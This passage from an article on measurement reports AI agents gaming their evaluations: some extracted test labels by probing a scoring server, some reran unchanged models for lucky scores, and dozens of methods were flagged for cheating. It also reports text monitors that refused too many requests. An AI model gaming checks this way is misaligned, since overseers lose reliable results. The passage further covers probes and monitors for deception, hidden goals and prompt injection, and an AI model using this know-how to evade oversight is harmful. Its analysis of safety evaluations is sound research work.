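Observations of ordinary training led to the soft-frozen version. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved.

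Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines nearly match full training. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability (compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder), 0.69 on sparse probing (compared with 0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (compared with 0.72). *Sparse probing* classifies texts, for example by sentiment, using only the single most relevant feature. *Causal editing* tries to change one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The causal editing score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

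The table shows the results on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for one common type of autoencoder. The last row is a trivial baseline: predicting the average activation, guessing the class, or making no edit at all. (An edit that does nothing gets about 0 for changing the target and 1 for leaving the rest alone.)

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
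|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Trivial baseline | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Picking the best baseline for each measure is a reasonable way to show that the measure can be misleading, but it doesn't show that a random dictionary is as good as a learned one.

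The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction. That rules out a close match, but not a similarity of 0.6.

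The interpretability result has a similar weakness. The score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both frozen-decoder versions have a fully trained encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

The frozen encoder is also the fairest floor for sparse probing, because probing too uses only the features' activity. On both probing and editing, it keeps a little over 60% of the trained autoencoder's lead over the trivial baseline, which is surprisingly high for random weights. Still, across three layers of two language models, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three training runs per version. On two of those layers, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a baseline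 could match them there with edits that did almost nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of autoencoders, and that narrower claim holds up. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random seeds. They also recommend looking at the gap between the design and the baselines on each measure separately, instead of declaring a pass or a fail.

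### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so we can't count how many an autoencoder has missed. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They set each autoencoder's total number of features and number of active features to match the data. A perfect score means recovering all 3,200.

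When all 3,200 features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. This is a useful positive control because it shows that a score near the ceiling is possible. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding only 3.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. The ceiling is less certain in this version because the rarest features appeared only about once in 300,000 samples, so the data may have contained too few examples of them to learn from. The ceiling is at least 43%, since TopK reached that level.

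The test shows that an autoencoder can explain 71% of the variance, a figure many researchers would accept on real activations, while missing more than 90% of the features. It doesn't show that excellent reconstruction can hide such a failure, because 71% is well short of the 100% that the true features, with the right activity, would explain in this noise-free artificial data. TopK's success may not carry over to real models, since its frozen versions also stayed close to the trained one on Gemma.

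### Descriptions of activations in words

Other methods have one language model, the describer, answer questions about the activations of another, the target. For example, a researcher can give the describer the target's activations for "United States" and ask for the country's currency. But the describer could answer correctly by recovering the input words from the activations and then using facts learned in its own training.

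Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, set a floor by giving the same kind of model the text and the question, but no activations. They tested two methods. LIT trains the describer on activations from the whole input, and Patchscopes inserts one activation into an untrained copy of the model. The table gives the average accuracy on six kinds of fact:

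| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the floor on average, even though Patchscopes had an advantage. It inserts the activation at each layer in turn and counts as correct if any resulting answer is right.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model's accuracy was close to LIT's on most kinds of fact (0.82 compared with 0.79 on currencies, for example). A describer can therefore succeed by recovering the text from the activations, without learning anything else about the target.

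To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The target learned the facts, but both describers scored zero on all six attributes. They also did the reverse, training the describer on the facts but not the target. A description based only on the target's knowledge would then score no better than guessing, yet the describers gave the answer from the describer's own training 12% to 50% of the time. Some of this was luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had many tries. But LIT reached 45% on favourite foods, which is hard to explain by guessing.

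The zeros are harder to interpret, because a model may have learned a fact without representing it in the activations the describer is given. In a larger experiment with invented people, a probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. A test like this needs its own ceiling, such as the accuracy of the best probe, before a low score counts against the describer.

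The same problem affects *activation oracles*, which are describers trained to answer many kinds of question. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that these are hard to evaluate partly because they can recover the input text.

Descriptions of a model's activations can beat a text-only floor, though. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies a method in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It received either the original text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations, and the test used 32 wordings of the question about each attribute. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

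This means that the descriptions revealed something the model did not state when asked directly, which is what the test was designed to measure. It doesn't mean that the activations contained information missing from the essays, because the essays were the model's only input. A classifier trained on the essays would be a stricter floor, and it might do as well as the descriptions.

### Explanations that fit equally well

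A finding that beats every null model may still be only one of several explanations that fit the evidence. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues argue that most common interpretability questions do not have identifiable explanations, and give a very small example.

Suppose a network has an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher wants to find the *circuit*, the part of the network that produces this behaviour. The usual test is to set everything outside a candidate circuit to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. The output is the same with only A, only B, or both, so all three candidates pass. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are equally small.

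A different experiment shows which explanation is right. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation that only B matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves the explanation that the circuit includes both A and B.

Someone who mistakenly believed that A was the whole circuit might disable it to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue because B would still produce it. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found a similar "hydra effect" in real language models, in which a model's behaviour survived the removal of a component that had seemed causally important.

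In the example, the researcher could see which experiment would separate the explanations. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody has a general method for finding the right experiment. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every explanation that still fits, such as "either A or B is sufficient", instead of choosing one. The same advice applies to probes. A probe on film reviews that beats a random network might be detecting sentiment or just the vocabulary that critics use for films they dislike. To find out, a researcher would have to test it on texts where the vocabulary doesn't match the sentiment, such as a glowing review of a film about an awful crime.

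## Expressing a result as a share of the gap between floor and ceiling

The best-known normalised score in alignment research is *performance gap recovered* (PGR). OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023 to study a weakness of training with human feedback. People can't reliably judge the work of a system far more capable than they are. For example, if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors may not know whether the code is safe to run.

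### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable system. They measured three scores on each task:

1. The *weak performance* is the score of the small model after training on correct labels.
2. The *weak-to-strong performance* is the score of the large model after training on labels that the small model produced, mistakes included.
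3. The *strong ceiling performance* is the score of the large model after training on correct labels.

PGR uses the first as the floor and the third as the ceiling:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

A student scores 0 if it copies its teacher exactly, including the errors, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The student can do better than its teacher because it is a large model that may already be able to do the task from its earlier training, so flawed labels are enough to bring the ability out.

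The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions. Students trained as reward models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training with human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models.

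A smaller experiment on recognising images shows what PGR leaves out. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, and it taught two newer networks:

| Student | Trained on correct labels | Trained on AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

ViT-B/8 is the better classifier by 3.5 points but has the lower PGR, because its ceiling is 11 points higher. It is still the better choice for anyone who needs a classifier. Its lower PGR shows that AlexNet's labels left more of its ability unused.

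Researchers can measure the ceiling only on tasks for which they have correct labels. They can use PGR to compare training methods on those tasks, but not to measure success on the tasks that motivate this research, which won't have such labels. Burns and colleagues also warn that the labeled tasks may be too easy a test, because their models had learned from text in which people do similar tasks well.

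### Nine Claude agents and one scoring server

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to automate the search for better methods. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Both had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

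The agents never had the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts on the data that guided the search.

Some agents exploited the scoring server directly. One tactic was to train with many random seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next generation. Another was to change a single prediction and see whether the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose, which revealed the correct label. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

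On mathematics and code, agents found ways to avoid the weak-to-strong problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. Others ran code against tests instead of asking a model whether it was right. Running the code could give a PGR above 1, because the ceiling is only what the student can learn to predict. Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

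The team then applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and its code score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. These results are stronger evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on those datasets, although the team allowed some retuning of settings.

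A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This is a raw gain, reported without a floor or ceiling. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say they tested a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. They suspect that they failed to draw out the base model's own preferences.

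### Safety headroom with an assumed ceiling

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task. The agents had to train small open models out of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was

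headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before the agents' training. This looks like PGR, but the ceiling is a perfect score, which nobody had shown to be attainable. The measured ceiling in PGR already allows for errors in the answer key, whereas a ceiling of 1 does not.

The share of the headroom that the agents closed ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking. For deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, against 20% for human researchers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 85% averages the best method from each run, while the 20% averages the ideas of six researchers who couldn't test or revise them. In the main deception run, the agents' best method closed 82%, and the best human idea that qualified closed 51%. Chen and colleagues report another human idea that closed 68% but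 didn't qualify because it damaged the model's other abilities too much.

Even the comparison of 82 with 51 overstates how well the agents did, because their score is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Some agents tried to take advantage of this noise. Of the 39 methods that the team flagged for cheating, 26 involved rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

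To see how much the assumed ceiling matters, suppose that there were just one deception benchmark and that the model scored 50% on it before training. Closing 85% of the headroom would then mean a score of 92.5%, and closing 20% would mean 60%. A lower attainable score would change the results as follows:

| Attainable score | Headroom closed by agents | Headroom closed by human ideas |
|---|---|---|
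| 100% | 85% | 20% |
| 95% | 94% | 22% |
| 90% | 106% | 25% |

Replacing an assumed ceiling of 1 with the true ceiling c multiplies every result by (1 − b) / (c − b), where b is the baseline. The agents' lead over the researchers therefore stays at about four to one whatever the ceiling. But if the ceiling is 95%, the share of the headroom left to close falls from 15% to 6%. Comparisons between failures also become unreliable. The 26% on sycophancy might reflect a problem that is hard to fix, or benchmarks on which no model could score much higher.

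There are two good reasons to suspect that the attainable score is below 100%. First, some of the grading may be faulty. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark before accepting it, but even if all 25 were sound, up to about 11% of the benchmark could plausibly be faulty. Second, a safer model must also remain useful. In a run that tackled ten failures at once on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6% on a similar measure of headroom. Another method scored 48.0%, but the team rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The ceiling for a model that must stay helpful may be well below that for a model that can refuse everything, but nobody has measured either ceiling.

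The main runs had a rather loose check on usefulness. A method passed unless the model's score on a capability test fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. For all ten failures, the winning methods lowered scores for following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. With the released model as a measured reference, the automated method closed about 90% as much of the gap as the full process, which is easier to interpret than 65% of an ideal. The 72% isn't a ceiling, because better training could exceed it.

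The size of the gain also depends on the test. Chen and colleagues checked their winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one model holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the deception score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7. If 1 is the ceiling, that drop closes 28% of the headroom, compared with 82% on the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes 86%, compared with 79% on the benchmarks.

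A mid-ranked method on the deception leaderboard did about as well in these conversations as the winner, so the final benchmark gains may have achieved little. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the underlying problem: nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers optimise substitutes and may not notice when a substitute misleads them. Chen and colleagues' study also appeared under a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which omits the word "reliably".

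### Errors grow as the gap shrinks

Suppose a student scores halfway between its floor and ceiling. How certain is the 0.50? The *delta method*, a standard approximation, estimates the error of a formula from the errors of its inputs. Let R be the normalised score (s − f) / (c − f). Raising s by one point raises R by 1 / (c − f). Raising the floor by one point lowers R by (1 − R) / (c − f), and raising the ceiling by one point lowers it by R / (c − f). If the three errors are independent, with standard errors σₛ, σ_f and σ_c, then

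SE(R) ≈ √(σₛ² + (1 − R)²σ_f² + R²σ_c²) / (c − f)

With a standard error of 1 point on each score, two results that look identical turn out very differently:

| Floor | Ceiling | Score | Normalised score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| 60 | 100 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

The numerator is the same in both cases, √1.5 or about 1.22 points, so dividing it by a gap of 4 points instead of 40 makes the error ten times as large. The result with the 4-point gap is compatible with both a student that learned nothing beyond its teacher and one that reached the ceiling.

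Even this interval is too narrow when the gap is small, because the delta method treats the formula as a straight line, while the ratio rises steeply as the gap approaches zero. *Fieller's method*, which accounts for this curvature, gives −0.33 to 1.33 for the first row. If the gap were below about 2.8 points, the method would give no finite interval, because the data would no longer rule out a gap of zero.

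The errors are often correlated. If all three models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all three scores, and adding the same amount to each leaves R unchanged. Researchers can account for this with a *bootstrap*. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recompute all three scores and R, and do this thousands of times.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) contains a real example, from a benchmark of competition mathematics:

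| Test questions | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 9.34 | 17.58 | 20.12 | 76.44% |

With 500 questions, the delta method gives a standard error of about 31 percentage points for the PGR if the errors are independent, so the 100% was imprecise. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is about 6 points. The PGR dropped mainly because the student's score fell by two points. The paper attributes the drop to the teacher's lower score on the full set, but that can't be the cause, because a student level with its ceiling has a PGR of 100% whatever its teacher scores.

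Adding test questions doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models train on their own answers, found that one method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different random seeds, a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If a single student's score were that uncertain and the gap were 10 points, this variation alone would give its PGR a standard error of 0.35. Researchers should therefore train each of the three models several times and include the variation between runs in the interval.

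### Scores below 0 and above 1

According to *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study of weak-to-strong training, PGR usually falls between 0 and 1. A negative PGR means that the student did worse than its teacher, which is serious if the teacher stands for a human supervisor. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces negative values with 0 in its definition of PGR, so a student that did worse than its teacher gets the same score as one that only matched it.

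Chen and colleagues lose the same information when they combine benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions and takes the nth root. They set the score to zero if a model fails to improve on even one benchmark. For example, agents that optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of its headroom, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The ordinary average is 20%, but the combined score is 0. The rule rightly discourages agents from sacrificing one benchmark for another, but readers need the separate figures to see where a model improved and where it got worse.

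A score above 1 means that the student scored higher than its supposed ceiling. Possible causes are noise, leaked labels, and a badly trained ceiling model.

In the worst case, the ceiling falls below the floor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified mathematical setting. A strong model that starts from random weights can fail to learn a hard task even from correct labels, while the weak teacher does better than chance. The PGR is then meaningless. If the teacher scores 60, the "ceiling" model 50 and the student 55, the PGR is (55 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 0.50, which suggests that the student recovered half of the gap even though it did worse than its teacher.

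### Averaging ratios over tasks

Suppose a student scores 81 on a task with a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 90, and 86 on another with a floor of 88 and a ceiling of 90. The PGRs are 0.70 and −1.00, and their average is −0.15. Two more points on the second task would raise the average to 0.35, although the gap between floor and ceiling on that task is only two points.

Dividing the sum of the gains by the sum of the gaps gives (21 − 2) / (30 + 2), or 0.59. This ratio is far more stable, but it mostly reflects the tasks with large gaps. Burns and colleagues reported medians over tasks instead. Extreme values have little effect on a median, but a task with a gap of 2 points counts as much as one with a gap of 30.

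It is often better to leave out tasks without a usable gap. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on 25 datasets. It excluded four because the teacher, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999 out of 1 on them. Students beat their teachers on the other 21. A rule like this is fair if it depends only on the floor and ceiling and researchers set it in advance. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the tasks on which the student did badly.

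Chen and colleagues set such a rule before training. They accepted a benchmark only if the model's baseline was between 0.05 and 0.9, which guarantees at least 10 points of headroom below a perfect score. Even 10 points can be small relative to the noise, because their benchmarks average about 200 questions. At that size, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, a fifth of the headroom.

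Measuring progress as a share of the gap instead of in points can also change the conclusion. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) studied whether extra training narrowed the differences between a model's abilities in 240 pairs of subjects. None of the differences shrank by 5 points or more, but 30 shrank by at least 10% of their original size. Randomly reassigning the same gains to subjects gave a floor of about 14 pairs for the first measure and 78 for the second, so the training did worse than chance on both.

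### Ceilings that move

The strong ceiling in PGR is the score of one model after one training run. Better training would raise it and lower every PGR based on it. Suppose the floor is 60, the student scores 70, and three attempts at training the ceiling model score 74, 76 and 80. The PGR is 0.71, 0.63 or 0.50, depending on which attempt the researcher uses. A researcher who chooses after seeing the student's score can pick the attempt that gives the highest PGR without changing any data.

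A method that helps the student may also help the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues gave their reward models an extra round of training on the text of the replies, without the preference labels. This improved both the students and the models trained on correct labels, so they handled the comparison well by giving the ceiling model the extra round too. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 points, though the rise would have looked larger against the old ceiling.

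One of the agents' methods in the April study, with a PGR of 0.93, combines 16 trained models and has each of them judge every pair of replies in both orders. Both steps would probably also help a model trained on correct labels. Unless the ceiling model gets them too, part of the 0.93 comes from the extra models rather than from better use of the teacher's labels.

Correct labels can also leak into the student's score. Burns and colleagues tried stopping the student's training when it scored best on the correct test labels. This raised PGR by about 5 points for reward models and 15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call this cheating and don't consider it a valid method, since a supervisor without correct labels couldn't do it.

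Sometimes a different reference point is more useful for deciding whether to use a weak teacher. The teacher learned from correct labels, so a developer who has such a teacher also has at least a few correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* therefore also compares the student with a strong model trained directly on a limited set of correct labels. If that model does better, the developer should train on the labels directly instead of using the weak teacher, even if the PGR is high.

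Another option is to measure the ceiling separately. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses a perfect score as the ceiling when it compares progress on different kinds of problem, because kinds with lower starting scores have more room to gain. But a perfect score could not show whether training had taught the model anything new. To test that, the paper counts the problems that the original model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The trained model never exceeded that level, so it had become more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time.

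### What to report

A paper that gives a normalised score should also give the raw floor, score and ceiling, each with an interval. In the first example of error propagation, the paper would report a teacher score of 60 (58 to 62), a student score of 62 (60 to 64), a ceiling of 64 (62 to 66) and a PGR of 0.50 (−0.33 to 1.33). Readers can then recalculate the ratio if someone later finds a better ceiling. The paper should also state how many test questions and training runs the intervals cover, and how many methods the researchers tried before choosing the one reported.

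In some cases it is better to leave out the ratio and report only the raw scores:

- The 95% interval for the gap includes zero, or the ceiling is below the floor.
- The three scores come from different test questions or different versions of the grader.
- The researchers chose the floor or ceiling after seeing the result.

An assumed ceiling is a milder problem, and a clear label solves most of it. The deception result can accurately be described as having "closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score", but "closed 85% of the safety gap" suggests that someone has measured how safe the model could become.

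## Using both reference points in safety evaluations

Researchers use many safety evaluations to answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply is a lie or how often a model misbehaves. They can often measure both a floor and a ceiling for these questions, though nobody has measured how safe a model could become.

### Lie detectors and text-only floors

Suppose a probe sorts a model's replies into lies and honest answers with an accuracy of 0.81. With shuffled labels it scores 0.50, and errors in the labels limit any detector to 0.88. The probe covers 0.31 of the 0.38 between this floor and ceiling, or 82%. But a classifier that reads only the text of the replies scores 0.74. If that score is used as the floor, the probe covers 0.07 of 0.14, or 50%.

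The 82% measures how far the probe beats guessing, and the 50% measures how much the activations add beyond the text. An auditor who wants access to a company's model should look at the 50%, because the replies are available without that access.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured this gain on four open models. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes when told to lie, and small neural networks learned to detect the lies. Networks given only the text of the question and reply had AUROCs ranging from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Adding full access to the activations raised both to 0.99, a gain of 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma.

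The comparison probably favors the activations. The text classifier used little more than word counts, so a language model given the same replies might set a higher floor. The activations also came from models whose input included the instruction to lie, while the text classifier's input did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their networks may partly have learned to detect that instruction. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from training.

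One common test design leaves no headroom above the floor. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. Every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a classifier that read only the prompt would score 1. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but those scores are not evidence that the probes detect falsehood.

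*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) then put the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. The score of a probe trained on the model's answers to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it usually rated the true answer as the lie. In a separate test, where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, the same probe scored 0.141. The probe seems to have learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies lying in training data. A new probe, trained on examples in which the model had to disobey to tell the truth, scored 0.976 under the shared role-play prompt.

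*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's score as evidence about a model's internals only if it beats both the most common answer and the text-only floor, a classifier trained on the prompt. This rule uses the probe's best score from several attempts, so the text classifier should get as many. Another check is to combine the probe with a model that reads the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that the combination often did better than either alone, which suggests that each detected something the other didn't.

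### Lies that read like honest answers

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only where the transcript doesn't settle the answer. This holds for perfect monitors. Real ones miss things, so an activation probe can also do better by detecting what a text monitor overlooked.

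Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested both situations. In the first, AI agents worked on an ordinary task, and some also pursued a hidden one. The evidence was in their actions, which a text monitor could read:

| Test | Best text monitor | Best probe | Share of gap above chance | Share of gap above text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97% | 43% |
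| BashArena | 97.6% | 98.0% | 96% | 17% |

(The scores are AUROCs. The shares assume a ceiling of 100%, which is slightly too high because a language model supplied the labels.)

The text floor may also be too low, since Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models blocked too many requests to serve as monitors in one of the main comparisons. But the probes cost orders of magnitude less to run than the text monitors, so a developer might choose them even if the scores were equal.

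In the second situation, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning, so the transcripts looked the same. A text-only classifier can't do better than chance on them, but the best probe had an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe could have been responding to some unrelated difference between the two models, so the team also compared denials of a model's true goal with denials of other goals. The AUROC reached 99.7% in the best case.

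### Ceilings for lie detectors

Few studies of lie detectors give a ceiling. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) estimated one by training a probe on half of each test set and scoring it on the other half. Its AUROC averaged 0.93, while an ordinary probe trained on other lies averaged 0.47. The ordinary probe's low score therefore doesn't mean that the activations lack the information needed to distinguish lies from honest statements.

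When models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the ordinary probe scored 0.13 to 0.14. Reversing its predictions would have given about 0.87, not far below the ceiling of 0.95. But nobody could know to reverse them without labelled examples of that kind of lie.

The 0.93 is an estimate of what one type of probe can do, and a better type might exceed it. The score may also partly reflect wording clues specific to each test set. A text classifier trained on the same halves would show how much those clues contribute.

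*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) sets its ceiling by choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results. These probes raised the AUROC by 0.108 over the baseline, while the best single probe raised it by 0.032. Some of the 0.108 gain must be luck, because the study drew on 2,000 probes.

### Flagging everything

A detector that flags every reply catches every lie. Its accuracy is only the share of replies that are lies, but some measures reward it. The *F1 score* combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are lies, with *recall*, the share of lies that the detector flags. If a share π of the items are lies, flagging everything gives

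F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A detector that flags every item has an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are lies. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports this floor for a set of human-written texts, half of them deceptive. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.12 on the deceptive texts, far below the floor, because it flagged very few. But about 93% of the texts it flagged were deceptive, so its flags were more informative than those of a detector that flags everything. A reader who saw only the F1 scores would wrongly rank GPT-4o-mini lower.

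The same trivial detector has an F1 of only 0.02 if one item in 100 is a lie. Good detectors also lose precision when what they detect is rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the alarms are real, but if 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are. The AUROC is the same in both cases. Flagging everything in the rarer case would have a precision of 0.1%, so 8.3% is a large improvement, but it may still be too low for the people who handle the alarms.

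### Correcting a judge's count

Many safety evaluations report the rate of a behavior, such as the share of conversations in which a model deceives the user. A second language model usually judges which conversations contain the behavior, and it makes mistakes. The floor is the rate at which this judge flags conversations known not to contain the behavior, and the ceiling is the rate at which it flags conversations known to contain it.

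Let f be the floor, c the ceiling and θ the true rate of misbehaviour. The judge flags a share c of the bad transcripts and a share f of the good ones, so the rate it reports is

p = θc + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (c − f)

This is the normalised score again, and here it is the share of transcripts that are bad. Epidemiologists call it the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests. If the floor is 2%, the ceiling is 80%, and a judge flags 3% of a model's transcripts, the true rate is 1/78, or about 1.3%.

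Small changes in the floor matter far more than they do for most benchmarks:

| Floor | Ceiling | True rate if the judge flags 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 80% | 0 |

Halving the ceiling doubles the estimate, but raising the floor by one point reduces it to zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

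*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to language-model judges and adds an interval that allows for errors in f and c. In one example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a model that got everything wrong would still score 30%. About 200 human-labelled answers are enough in this example to get an interval less than 10 points wide.

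An interval that wide is useless for a rate near 1%. Suppose the judge has scored 10,000 transcripts, and the 2% floor comes from 500 known-good ones. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 2.9%. With 10,000 known-good transcripts, it would run from 0.7% to 1.8%, but that is a lot for people to check.

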